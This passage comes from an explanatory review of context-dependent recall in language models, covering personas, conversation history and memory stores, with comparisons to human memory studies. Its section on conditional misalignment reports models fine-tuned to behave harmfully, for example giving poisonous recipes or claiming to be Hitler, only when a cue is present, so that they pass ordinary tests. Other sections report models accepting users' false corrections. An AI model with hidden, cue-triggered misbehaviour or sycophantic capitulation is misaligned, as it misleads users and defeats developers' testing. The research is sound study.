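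The rate of a behaviour on the training subject predicted its rate on another subject fairly well, even across different models. Adjusting common training settings, such as the learning rate, mostly reduced the spread of unsafe advice by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers worked better. When a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, the behaviour spread less to other subjects than it did when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. These results don't show how far the behaviours would spread between personas, but they are a reason not to generalise from goblins to every habit.

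### Habits that only appear with a cue

A habit can also seem absent because the test lacks something that was present in training. A model may learn to show a trait mainly when some feature of its training data is present, such as a system prompt, a topic or a format. Researchers call this conditionalization.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a harmful version of this pattern. Bad behaviour learned in narrow training can spread to unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Developers have tried to prevent it by adding good examples to the training data or training on them afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that the resulting models passed the usual tests but still behaved badly when a question resembled the harmful training data.

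In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Other experiments used code with security flaws. The cue was either a system prompt asking for the answer as a piece of Python text or, in one case, a statement that the answer was for a class. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming:

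| Model and training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, flawed code followed by 10,000 good examples | Near 0 | 0.41 |

The last figure is small, so later training on good examples removed nearly all of the problem in this case, but the mixtures left much more of it. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have concluded that they had not learned the bad behaviour.

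Inoculation prompting deliberately ties an unwanted trait to a cue. Developers train the model with a system prompt that asks for the trait, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to show the trait only on request.

Dubiński and colleagues tried this with training data that made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked its name in that format. They then repeated the training with an inoculating system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied greatly between models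 trained in the same way, and a different inoculation prompt confined the persona much better.

Inoculation can also confine wanted traits to the training prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give the example of teaching a model to answer in French from examples that are all in capital letters. If every example has a prompt asking for capitals, nothing in the data shows that the model should answer in French without that prompt. Without the prompt, the model may then use both French and capitals less.

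Dymkiewicz and colleagues added safe examples, which lacked the unwanted trait, under various other prompts. In five experiments, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and models retained more of the wanted trait under ordinary prompts. A set of distinct safe examples making up 5 per cent of the training data was enough if repeated until it accounted for a quarter of the training.

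This may help explain why the goblin habit and the poisonous recipe habit spread differently. The recipe data contained thousands of safe dishes, which showed the model where not to use poison. When Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", nothing in the data showed the model where to leave goblins out, and the habit spread. Their penalty and the original answers they mixed in supplied that information. But contrast cannot be the only influence, because when the model was trained on the same goblin examples under some of the more distant personas, the habit stayed almost entirely within those personas even without contrast.

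### Whether facts would spread in the same way

None of these experiments tested whether a model could recall a newly taught fact under another persona. There are reasons to expect facts to spread either more or less widely than habits.

A question about a fact usually contains a good cue, whichever persona answers it. Nothing in a request for a recipe calls for mentioning a goblin, so the persona may be the model's best cue. The experiment on capitals partly supports this, because an irrelevant passage before the question did no harm, but the passage was not a persona.

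A new habit also has to compete with an old one. The default persona already writes without goblins, and ordinary training examples keep reinforcing that. An invented fact may have no competing answer, because the model has never given another answer to the question. But the model may have learned to say that it doesn't know, which would compete with the new fact in much the same way. No experiment described here tests this.

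Facts may spread less across personas than habits do because they are harder to express. Thousands of training examples can all teach the same goblin habit, and almost any later answer gives the model a chance to show it. A fact may appear only a few times in training, and the model has to retrieve exactly the right name. The failures with the list wording show how easily retrieval can fail, although they are only suggestive evidence about personas.

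A character can also have a reason to withhold a fact. The mill owner in 1880 should not talk about Oasis, but he could call his loom a goblin without breaking character. The experiments with Qwen and with historical characters found some withholding of this kind.

Fine-tuning a persona could also make older facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning suppressed abilities that a model had learned in pretraining, but asking in other ways brought them back. If a company fine-tuned a model to be Clio, the plain assistant might therefore pick up her habits and recall some facts less reliably than before.

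An experimenter could settle much of this by repeating the work of Zhao and colleagues with invented facts. The crossed design from the diving experiment would suit this, with one persona close to the default, one distant from it, and several others added at the test. If facts behave like habits, nearly every persona should be able to recall the facts taught to Clio, while more of those taught to the mill owner should be missing under other personas. The facts would have to be things both characters could know, such as the name of a fictional river.

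## Information given in a conversation or kept in a memory store

In most cases so far, the facts were in the model's weights. But much of what a chatbot needs to know comes from its user, either earlier in the same conversation or weeks before. Because the model is stateless, it can use this information only as text in its context window. This text can supply facts the weights lack, but it can also stop the model from giving an answer it gave correctly a few messages earlier.

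### Accepting a false correction

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested whether a model can still give the right answer after a user has persuaded it to accept a wrong one. For example, a model might correctly answer that Archduke Franz Ferdinand died in Sarajevo, then give in to a user who keeps insisting on Belgrade.

The researchers started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, the ones it answered correctly in two different wordings, which showed that it had stored the fact and could recall it. They then tried to get the model to accept one false answer to each question, using up to four messages. The first contradicted the model, the next two insisted, and the last claimed that a trusted reference supported the false answer. As soon as the model stated the false answer, they saved the conversation. Every later test started from its own copy,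 so no test could affect another.

Small models often accepted false answers. Llama 3.2 3B did so on 300 of its 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 159 of 287. Llama was the model that accepted Belgrade. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but gave no definite answer. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

To find out which part of the conversation mattered, Dutta and colleagues changed the text before the final question. The question itself stayed the same, and always came with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. These are the numbers of correct answers:

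| Text before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| Only the original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

Llama answered 16 of the 46 questions correctly with the full conversation in its context window, and 42 with a neutral history in which the assistant had replied only that it had noted the question. The full conversation included Llama's own correct answer from before the pressure began, so Llama had the right answer in both its weights and its context window but still failed to give it 30 times. It repeated the false answer in 17 of those cases and gave neither answer in the other 13.

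The other two models also did slightly better with the neutral history, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both had answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly with the full conversation, so they had little room to improve.

Llama did worse with its own correct answer in its context window than with no history. This difference was not significant after correction either, but if it is real, the instruction to disregard earlier claims may have led Llama to disregard its own. The scores also depend on small details of the set-up. An earlier run with a slightly different set-up gave 7 of 46 for the full conversation instead of 16.

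The facts were still in Llama's weights, so it either failed to retrieve them or retrieved them but left them out of its answers. In a separate set of 41 conversations, Dutta and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama gave to right and false answers. On average, the right answer was much more probable than the false ones before the pressure and much less probable when Llama gave in. When they asked again in the same conversation, the right answer was again more probable, but by less than a third of the original margin. Llama had apparently not lost access to the fact.

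Patching hidden states, which had worked well with the fictional capitals, corrected none of 13 wrong answers here, and the reverse patch disrupted none of 13 right ones. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 23 per cent.

### When a new conversation helps

Larger models that companies run on their own servers accepted the false answer less often under pressure. Dutta and colleagues tested six, from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, which accepted it between 4 and 22 per cent of the time. In the 87 cases where a model accepted the false answer, it later answered correctly 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. The two requests were worded slightly differently, but the result gives no sign that starting a new conversation generally helps.

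How a conversation presents a false claim can also affect whether a model repeats it. In 167 saved conversations with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, the researchers either kept the claim as a plain assertion or rewrote it as an unverified quotation. The models gave the false answer 70 times after the assertion and 13 times after the quotation, with nearly all of the difference coming from Llama. The rewriting removed the assistant's agreement and added a warning, so either change could have helped.

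Starting a new conversation also discards true information. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule for catching users' false corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, the software resubmitted the question twice without the earlier conversation and returned the result only if the two new answers agreed. This removed the two lasting false answers among 200 cases. But when the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 of 200 to none, because the new conversations didn't include the correction.

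Three small models were poor at telling true corrections from false ones and mostly followed the user's latest claim, regardless of the evidence. After accepting a false answer, they returned to the right one in 108 of 115 cases when the user asserted it without evidence. When the user instead asserted a false answer and supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, they answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases.

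Researchers testing personas should start a new conversation for each persona and question, or give every persona exactly the same history. Otherwise, if the plain assistant has just agreed with a user about Belgrade and Clio has not, a difference between their answers may have nothing to do with the Clio persona.

### A fact in the weights against a fact in the prompt

A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorised by stating a false claim without arguing for it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with texts that stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models could answer with the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. The test covered 218 countries and other subjects, such as who wrote a book or which sport an athlete plays.

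Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorised, though this varied between model families. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. Averaged over all subjects, it made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer 13 percentage points less often, while one version of the Ministral-3 models gave it 21 points more often.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the text about Poland ended with an ordinary question and a space for the answer, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the text contained the same false statement but ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 95 per cent of the time. Perhaps "of course" suggests that a well-known fact will follow, whereas a question straight after a statement looks like a reading exercise.

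In the experiment on fictional capitals, a change of wording could leave a model unable to retrieve a fact. Here the model has two answers available, and the wording affects which one it gives. A persona prompt might also affect which answer it gives. If Clio's prompt made a model treat the supplied text as museum notes, she might repeat an error that the plain assistant would correct, even though both could retrieve the right answer.

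Irrelevant text between the false statement and the question also changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. Inserting a passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells made Pythia-2.8B give the answer from the prompt 93 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent. The same passage made Qwen3-4B give it 28 percentage points less often. A fluent passage that supported the false claim made all 31 models give the answer from the prompt more often.

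A model can repeat a false statement from the prompt because it has no stored fact that contradicts it. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without the false statement. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors, so their agreement with the prompt did not show that it had overridden a stored fact. The researchers conclude that these models had never stored who wrote the books. That may well be right, but they tested each subject with only one wording, which might have missed some stored facts.

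The models tested had at most 32 billion weights and completed raw text instead of answering in a chat. The results are a reason to keep the wording and surrounding text the same when comparing personas, but they don't show how often a large commercial chatbot would call London the capital of Poland.

### Facts in the prompt that call up a persona

Text in the context window can also affect which persona the model adopts. Berczi and colleagues made Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler by giving it harmless biographical questions and answers, then tested whether they could tie this persona to a cue.

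In one experiment, the prompt contained equal numbers of two kinds of example. One kind gave details of Hitler's life between a start tag and an end tag. The other had no tags and gave an ordinary assistant's replies, such as that an AI has no birthplace. When a new question had the tags, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant.

The researchers then swapped the tags so that they marked the assistant's replies instead. The model stayed an assistant when the question had tags and took on the Hitler persona when it did not. The tags themselves therefore did not suggest Hitler. The model had learned from the examples which kind of reply went with the tags, without any change to its weights.

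These results don't show whether the tags affect recall, because the test questions asked the model for its own name, birthplace and parents. An assistant that says it has no birthplace may still know where Hitler was born. The results do resemble context-dependent memory, since the same examples are in the window each time and influence the answer mainly when the matching cue is present. An experimenter could test recall by asking where Hitler was born, with and without the tags. If the model answered equally well both times, the tags would affect only which persona it adopts.

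Berczi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona only when a tag was present, then tried to undo this by putting an ordinary assistant's replies in the prompt. Replies with the tag cut the share of answers in which the model identified as Hitler from 60 per cent to zero. Replies without the tag did not reduce the share, so the correction did not carry over from one context to the other. The share with these replies was 72 per cent, which the researchers read as an increase, but if they used 100 answers per condition, as in their main experiments, the difference could be chance.

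Without tags, biographical facts also shifted Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B towards the Hitler persona, though less readily than they shifted Llama. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds caused essentially no change of persona. To change the persona, the examples probably have to point to a character the model learned well in pretraining.

### From one conversation to the next

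A memory store carries information from one conversation to the next in four steps:

1. Software, often with the help of a language model, picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation, shortens it and writes it to the store. It may also change or delete older records.
2. When the user sends a new message, the software searches the store and selects a few records, usually those closest in meaning to the message.
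3. It inserts these records into the context window.
4. The model reads them along with the message and uses them in its answer, or fails to.

An error at any step can look like forgetting. Let *w* be the chance that the software saves a usable record, *s* the chance that it then selects and inserts that record, and *u* the chance that the model then uses it. Ignoring lucky guesses, the chance of a good answer is *w* × *s* × *u*. With hypothetical values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, that is about 50 per cent, even though no step fails more than 30 per cent of the time.

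*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced tests to find the step at which a memory store fails. It compared four open-source systems, Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, all using the same model to write the final answers. That model also acted as the judge. For each error, it used the full contents of the store and the records the system had selected to judge whether the information was missing, had lost an important detail, or was there but not selected. It agreed with human judges about the type of error 98 per cent of the time.

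| What the system had to remember | Questions | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| A rule with a condition: Sylas draws maps only after a negotiation | 200 | The summary lost the condition |
| Several tastes of one user: fedoras, beanies and bucket hats | 100 | The search missed some of them |
| Details from a long description: Yuki Tanaka can't eat shellfish | 300 | The summary dropped details, or Mem0 never stored them |
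| A chain of habits: espresso leads to a phone call, which leads to a trip | 92 | The search missed a link |

In one case, a user described a man called Thorne who builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory store recorded that he builds clockwork figures and has a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't start a full build but might tinker. It could not recover the threshold because the original conversation was no longer in its context window.

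No system was best at everything. StructMem, which stores a network of connected events, did well on conditions and chains but very badly at collecting several tastes. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, had the opposite strengths. Selecting 20 records instead of 5 helped mainly with collecting several tastes, and using a stronger model for the systems' internal work did not generally help.

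Garg and colleagues tried keeping every conversation word for word. This ruled out bad summaries but made it harder for the search to find all the relevant pieces. Keeping full conversations was rarely the best method, though it often beat at least one of the four systems.

### Recalling a preference without acting on it

A model may fail to use information even when it has been saved correctly. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The software saves the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

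Researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. For each preference, they asked a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate session, they gave the system a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Without any history, the models answered fewer than 3 per cent of the direct questions correctly, so they could rarely guess the answers.

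Recall depended heavily on how the user had revealed the preference. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that some of the systems answered correctly. The first two had the user's whole history in the context window, and the last two used a memory store.

| System | Stated directly | Mentioned in passing | Implied by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
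| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 52.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-4o-mini could read every conversation but recalled only 9 per cent of the preferences that users had mentioned in passing. A model can therefore miss information that is in its context window. Adding the memory store Mem0 raised the figure to 31 per cent, probably because a short list of facts is easier to use than a long history. Adding Zep, another memory store, made recall worse.

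The systems acted on preferences less often than they recalled them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best system by this measure, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could state. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 16 per cent with the whole history and 55 per cent with Mem0. Health preferences had the lowest rate. Similarly, Qwen3-32B endorsed a report about AI systems but did not apply it to workplace decisions.

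The picnic test may exaggerate the problem. A system passed only if a separate language model rated its reply as taking more account of the preference than a reply from the system's own model without any memory. If the reply without memory already suggested an indoor picnic, a sensible reply with memory might not have passed.

### Which assistant can read which memories

Commercial assistants also limit where a memory can appear. Claude's users can group related chats into projects. According to Anthropic, Claude can use a project's own memory and memory from chats outside projects when working in that project, but not memory from other projects. It can also use the project's memory in chats outside projects. To keep a project's memory fully separate, a user has to turn off a setting called "Use account memory".

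According to another version of Anthropic's help page *How does Claude's memory work?*, each project has a separate memory space. Anthropic said the same when it announced the feature, explaining that confidential discussions should stay apart from general work. The rules can also depend on where the software runs. Claude Cowork shares its memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud, but doesn't use memory when it runs on the user's computer.

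ChatGPT has two main kinds of memory, which users can switch on or off. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details the user has asked it to remember. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but does not remember everything in them. Both kinds carry over between conversations. Users who want a conversation without memory can use a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

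Users can also build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, which are closer to separate personas. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI planned to give each GPT its own memory, separate from those of other GPTs and the main ChatGPT. Since this was only a plan, a tester would need to check how GPTs behave now.

| Where the user is chatting | Memories the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| Claude, outside any project | Account memory and what it learned in projects |
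| Claude, in a project | That project's memory and account memory |
| Claude, in a project with account memory off | That project's memory only |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Saved memories and past chats, if switched on |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | None |

These rules can produce results that look exactly like context-dependent memory. Suppose an experimenter tells one set of facts to the plain assistant and another to Clio, and each has a separate memory store. Each would recall all of its own facts and none of the other's, a context effect of 100 percentage points. The persona would have had no effect on the model's recall, because the software never gave the model the other set of facts.

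Shared memory can make a model seem to recall a fact under a second personality when the software has just supplied it. For example, an experimenter might teach ChatGPT a fact in one chat, delete the chat and ask for the fact under another personality. The fact may still be available, because according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the same information may also be in files or connected apps.

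### Pasting the record into the prompt

An experimenter can tell a fault in the memory store from a fault in the model by pasting the record straight into the prompt instead of retrieving it from the store. Feng and colleagues did this for the 722 cases in which a model using Mem0 had stated a user's preference but then failed to act on it. They first pasted in the part of the old conversation that revealed the preference. If that didn't help, they pasted in a plain statement of the preference, for example that the user has a pollen allergy.

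The old conversation was enough in 31 per cent of the cases, so the researchers attributed the failure to the search. In another 53 per cent, only the plain statement worked, so they concluded that the model had failed to understand the conversation. In the remaining 16 per cent, the model did not use even the plain statement.

When users had stated the preference directly, the search caused 49 per cent of the failures. The same system had found the preference when asked about it. A request for picnic ideas doesn't mention allergies, so a search for records with a similar meaning can easily miss one about pollen. Human recall also depends on a suitable cue, but here the search software has to use the cue to find the record before the model receives it.

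The 53 per cent may include more search failures. Mem0 normally stores short facts rather than whole conversations, and the direct question had shown that the store held enough to answer from. If the search had found that fact again during the picnic task, the model might have used it as well as it used the pasted statement. Pasting in the exact stored record would have settled this.

The same method works for comparing personas. Suppose a visitor has told a museum's assistant that she uses a wheelchair. The plain assistant later suggests step-free routes in 72 per cent of attempts, but Clio does so in only 36 per cent. The experimenter first checks that the record exists, then pastes it into both prompts, in the same words and the same place:

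| Invented example | Record left to the store | Record pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 72% | 80% |
| Clio, if the store is at fault | 36% | 80% |
| Clio, if the persona is at fault | 36% | 40% |

In the second row, the software inserts the record in only 45 per cent of Clio's conversations, and she uses it in 80 per cent of those, or 36 per cent of the total (0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36). A separate store or a restrictive access rule could cause the low insertion rate. The search could also cause it if the software includes the persona's own replies in the query. A mill owner's replies about looms and carriages might retrieve different records from a museum guide's replies.

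In the third row, the software inserts the record 90 per cent of the time, but Clio uses it in only 40 per cent of those cases, or 36 per cent overall (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). A better search would barely help. The experimenter could ask Clio directly whether the visitor uses a wheelchair. If she says yes, she can recall the record but is failing to apply it.

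## How far the comparison with human memory holds

The diving experiment is a good design for testing personas, whatever kind of memory a model has. Using findings about people to predict how models will behave is riskier. For example, a persona might be a weak cue because hundreds of facts share it, but that guess is reasonable only if models and people retrieve information in similar ways.

### Memory tests designed for people

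In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave a list-learning test to GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights that had not been fine-tuned as a chatbot. The model read up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, then "Paul has a". Janik counted the answer as correct if the right word was the most likely noun.

GPT-J best recalled facts near the beginning and end of the list, as people do. Also as in people, extra detail about Paul's guitar made the guitar easier to recall, repeating the list helped more after a gap, and new facts about the same people reduced recall more than meaningless text of similar length. But recall was very poor straight after the list and improved as Janik inserted up to about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" before the question, a result with no obvious human counterpart.

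Janik thinks the model learned most of these patterns from its training text, which people wrote in ways that suit their own memories. His evidence is that a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-J tracked word positions by the same method but did not recall the end of the list any better. If he is right, the similarities are better evidence about human writing than about how a model stores information.

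*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models. In one test, GPT-4.1 read 32 facts of the form "The doctor is in the park" and then answered questions such as "Is the doctor in the park?" Half the questions paired a person with a place from a different fact. Accuracy was 99.1 per cent when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5 per cent when each appeared in two. Psychologists call this the fan effect. The more facts a person learns about something, the harder it is to retrieve any one of them.

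A larger test used made-up objects and places, each appearing in up to 20 facts. As the number of facts per object rose from one to 20, the share of false pairs that GPT-4.1 accepted rose from 16.9 to 52.5 per cent, but it still recognised nearly all the true pairs (97.0 per cent with one fact and 98.8 per cent with 20). In one human study that Cao and colleagues cite, false acceptances also rose, from 9 to 22 per cent, as the number of facts rose from one to four, while recognition of true pairs did not consistently fall. In another, people also recognised fewer true pairs.

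Some of the other similarities are weaker than Cao and colleagues suggest. They count the model's lower accuracy on longer lists as human-like, but also note that this effect is small or absent in well-controlled recognition tests with people. In another test, people who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often falsely remember "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4 per cent of such related words, compared with 5.3 per cent of other new words, and the two open models accepted none.

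Unlike people, the models also recognised every word they had studied in these lists, and GPT-4.1 did so even after a break for arithmetic. A word's position in the list made no difference, but this doesn't contradict Janik's result, because an effect of position can't show up when every score is perfect. Cao and colleagues caution that similar behaviour does not show that models and people use the same mechanism.

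### Amnesia between identities

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, have two or more distinct identities. In one identity, they often report no memory of what happened in another. The identities share one brain, much as a model's personas can share one set of weights. In both cases, a missing answer can mean that the information was never stored, could not be retrieved or was withheld.

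In an experiment published in 2003, patients learned a list of words in one identity, then switched to an identity that reported no memory of the list and learned a second list. In the second identity, they still recalled words from the first list, and they recognised them two hours later. The study included 31 patients, according to *Elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia*. However, a word list is not personal, and the amnesia might mainly affect memories of a patient's own life.

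*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) tested for amnesia between identities using personal details, such as a favourite food or a best friend's name. Nine patients gave these details in two identities, one of which reported not knowing the other's answers. Two weeks later, in that identity, the patients memorised three unrelated target words. They then saw words on a screen and had 0.8 seconds to press "yes" for a target or "no" for any other word.

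People are slower to press "no" for a word that means something to them, even when "no" is the right response. These are the average response times in milliseconds:

| | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 462 | 487 | 491 |
| Actors imitating the disorder (23) | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Other volunteers (27) | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The volunteers had no second identity, so the words in their middle column were also irrelevant to them. The patients responded 26 milliseconds more slowly to the other identity's details than to irrelevant words, which suggests that they recognised those details. Huntjens and colleagues conclude that information passed between the identities without the patients realising it.

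The study had only nine patients, and their slower responses to their own details, which were meant to show that the test worked, were not statistically significant. Huntjens and colleagues argue that the recognition was not merely unconscious, because the patients did not rate the other identity's details as significantly more relevant to themselves than the irrelevant words. But the ratings were 3.7 for the details and 2.6 for the irrelevant words, out of 9, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The test also measured recognition, so it does not show that the patients could have produced the details themselves.

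The actors tried to hide their recognition and failed, but people can fake amnesia on other tests. In *Procedural memory in dissociative identity disorder* (2005), Huntjens, Postma and colleagues had patients practise a skill in one identity and tested it in another. The patients appeared to have amnesia, but volunteers told to imitate the disorder produced the same pattern. The researchers argue that a study can provide evidence for or against amnesia only if it includes such imitators or uses a test that people cannot fake.

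Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, compared patients with actors and with people who really had not received the information. The patients and actors heard one short story in each of two identities. About 45 minutes later, the researchers tested them on both stories in the first identity. One comparison group heard both stories, and another heard only the first. The table gives average percentages:

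| | Recalled, first story | Recalled, second story | Recognised, first story | Recognised, second story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (12) | 20 | 8 | 67 | 35 |
| Actors (14) | 39 | 0 | 83 | 1 |
| Heard only the first story (21) | 53 | 0 | 86 | 2 |
| Heard both stories (20) | 42 | 56 | 84 | 88 |

The patients said they had no memory of the second story, yet they recognised 35 per cent of its details. They accepted very few false details, so guessing cannot explain this. They had therefore stored at least some of the story and could retrieve part of it. But they recognised much less than people who had heard both stories without changing identity.

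Marsh and colleagues suggest that the patients believe one identity cannot have another's memories. This belief may stop them from searching for a memory, or from accepting it as their own when they find it. Either would fall between failing to retrieve a memory and not reporting it. The actors' scores make simple pretence less likely, but they show only how these actors pretended. A patient who withheld answers less consistently than the actors did could also have scored between the two comparison groups.

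Reinders, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022) think such experiments receive too much weight. In *The elusive search for a biomarker of dissociative amnesia*, they question whether the tests are as objective as their supporters claim, partly because the studies did not report that the researchers present were blind to the experimental tasks. They add that the experience of amnesia can be disabling whatever a memory test finds. The first objection applies less to Marsh's study, because the main researcher did not know who was a patient and who was an actor. The second is true, but it concerns patients' suffering rather than whether they can retrieve the information.

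*Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024) describes a study of 46 people that used material from their own lives and measures of brain activity. The dispute continues despite that paper's title. McNally and Huntjens published a corrected analysis of other researchers' combined results in *Does meta-analytic evidence support inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder?* (2025).

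For personas, the useful lesson is about method. When a character says "I don't remember", that is a report, and a tester needs other evidence to find out what the model can retrieve. Response times would be a poor measure for a model, but the probabilities it gives to its answers could serve the same purpose. Cao and colleagues calculated a score of this kind:

score = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

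Suppose the mill owner denies having heard of either Oasis or an invented band. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent for Oasis and 1 per cent for the invented band, the scores are −2.2 and −4.6. Both answers are "no", but the model has treated the two names differently. A tester would have to compare many names, because a familiar word in a name could raise its score even if the model recalled nothing about the band.

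Multiple-choice questions can also reveal pretence. Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, gave such a test to patients and to people who had never seen the material and could only guess. Somebody guessing among four options should get about five of 20 questions right, and would get none right only 0.3 per cent of the time. A character who misses all 20 is therefore probably avoiding the correct answers. A score of five is harder to interpret, because a good actor could also choose at random.

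### Recall in two languages

Bilingual people are another useful comparison, because changing language doesn't usually give them a reason to hide anything. In *Language-Dependent Recall of Autobiographical Memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) interviewed Russian-English bilinguals who had lived part of their lives in each language, asking for personal memories in response to prompt words. When interviewed in either language, people recalled more events from the part of their lives they had lived in that language.

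In a second experiment, Marian and Neisser varied the language of the interview and the language of the prompt words separately, and found that both affected which memories came to mind. The interview is like a persona prompt, which sets the background for the whole conversation, and the prompt word is like the question. For the small models that learned fictional capitals, by contrast, the wording just before the answer mattered greatly but an irrelevant passage before the question did not.

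Wu and colleagues' models are a closer parallel to the bilingual speakers. They were trained in English but could also recall the facts in four other languages, even though changing the language alters every word of the question. Changing the persona, by contrast, can leave the question unchanged.

This does not rule out a smaller advantage for the language of learning. To measure one, an experimenter could use the crossed design from the diving experiment, with English and Russian in place of land and water. Here is an invented result:

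| | Asked in English | Asked in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in English | 80% | 60% |
| Learned in Russian | 74% | 66% |

The model recalls 20 points fewer of the English facts when asked in Russian, but only 6 of those points, [(80 − 60) + (66 − 74)] / 2, are due to the context effect. The other 14 come from its generally weaker performance in Russian.

The human and model tests also use different kinds of questions. Marian and Neisser asked an open question to which any experience was a valid answer, so the language could affect which one came to mind first. The model tests use questions about particular facts, which have one right answer and usually contain a strong cue. A closer test would be to ask a model for any ten facts it had learned about a fictional country and count how many it had learned in each language.

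### Single events and accumulated knowledge

A diver who recalls hearing the word "kettle" on the sea bed is remembering an event from a particular time and place, which psychologists call episodic memory. A model learns most facts from many texts, all of which adjust the same weights, and training usually keeps no record of when or where each fact appeared. A persona prompt therefore has no single learning context to restore for most of what the model has learned.

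But much of human knowledge is like this too. People know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it, and psychologists call this semantic memory. When people recognised a detail, Marsh and colleagues asked them whether they remembered it happening or just knew that it had. A model's stored facts are more like the things people just know, so students' exam results, which depend little on the room, are a better guide to them than people's recall of word lists heard under water.

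Facts learned under only one persona could still be an exception. In the experiment with capitals, changing the model's hidden state during training changed which requests could later retrieve the facts. Training therefore left a usable trace of the context in the weights, though nothing suggests that the model could describe the occasion on which it learned the facts.

### Starting again from the same state

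An experimenter can return a model to the same state as often as necessary, whereas a diver is never in quite the same state twice. Cao and colleagues ran each condition only once because the open models they tested gave identical outputs to identical prompts.

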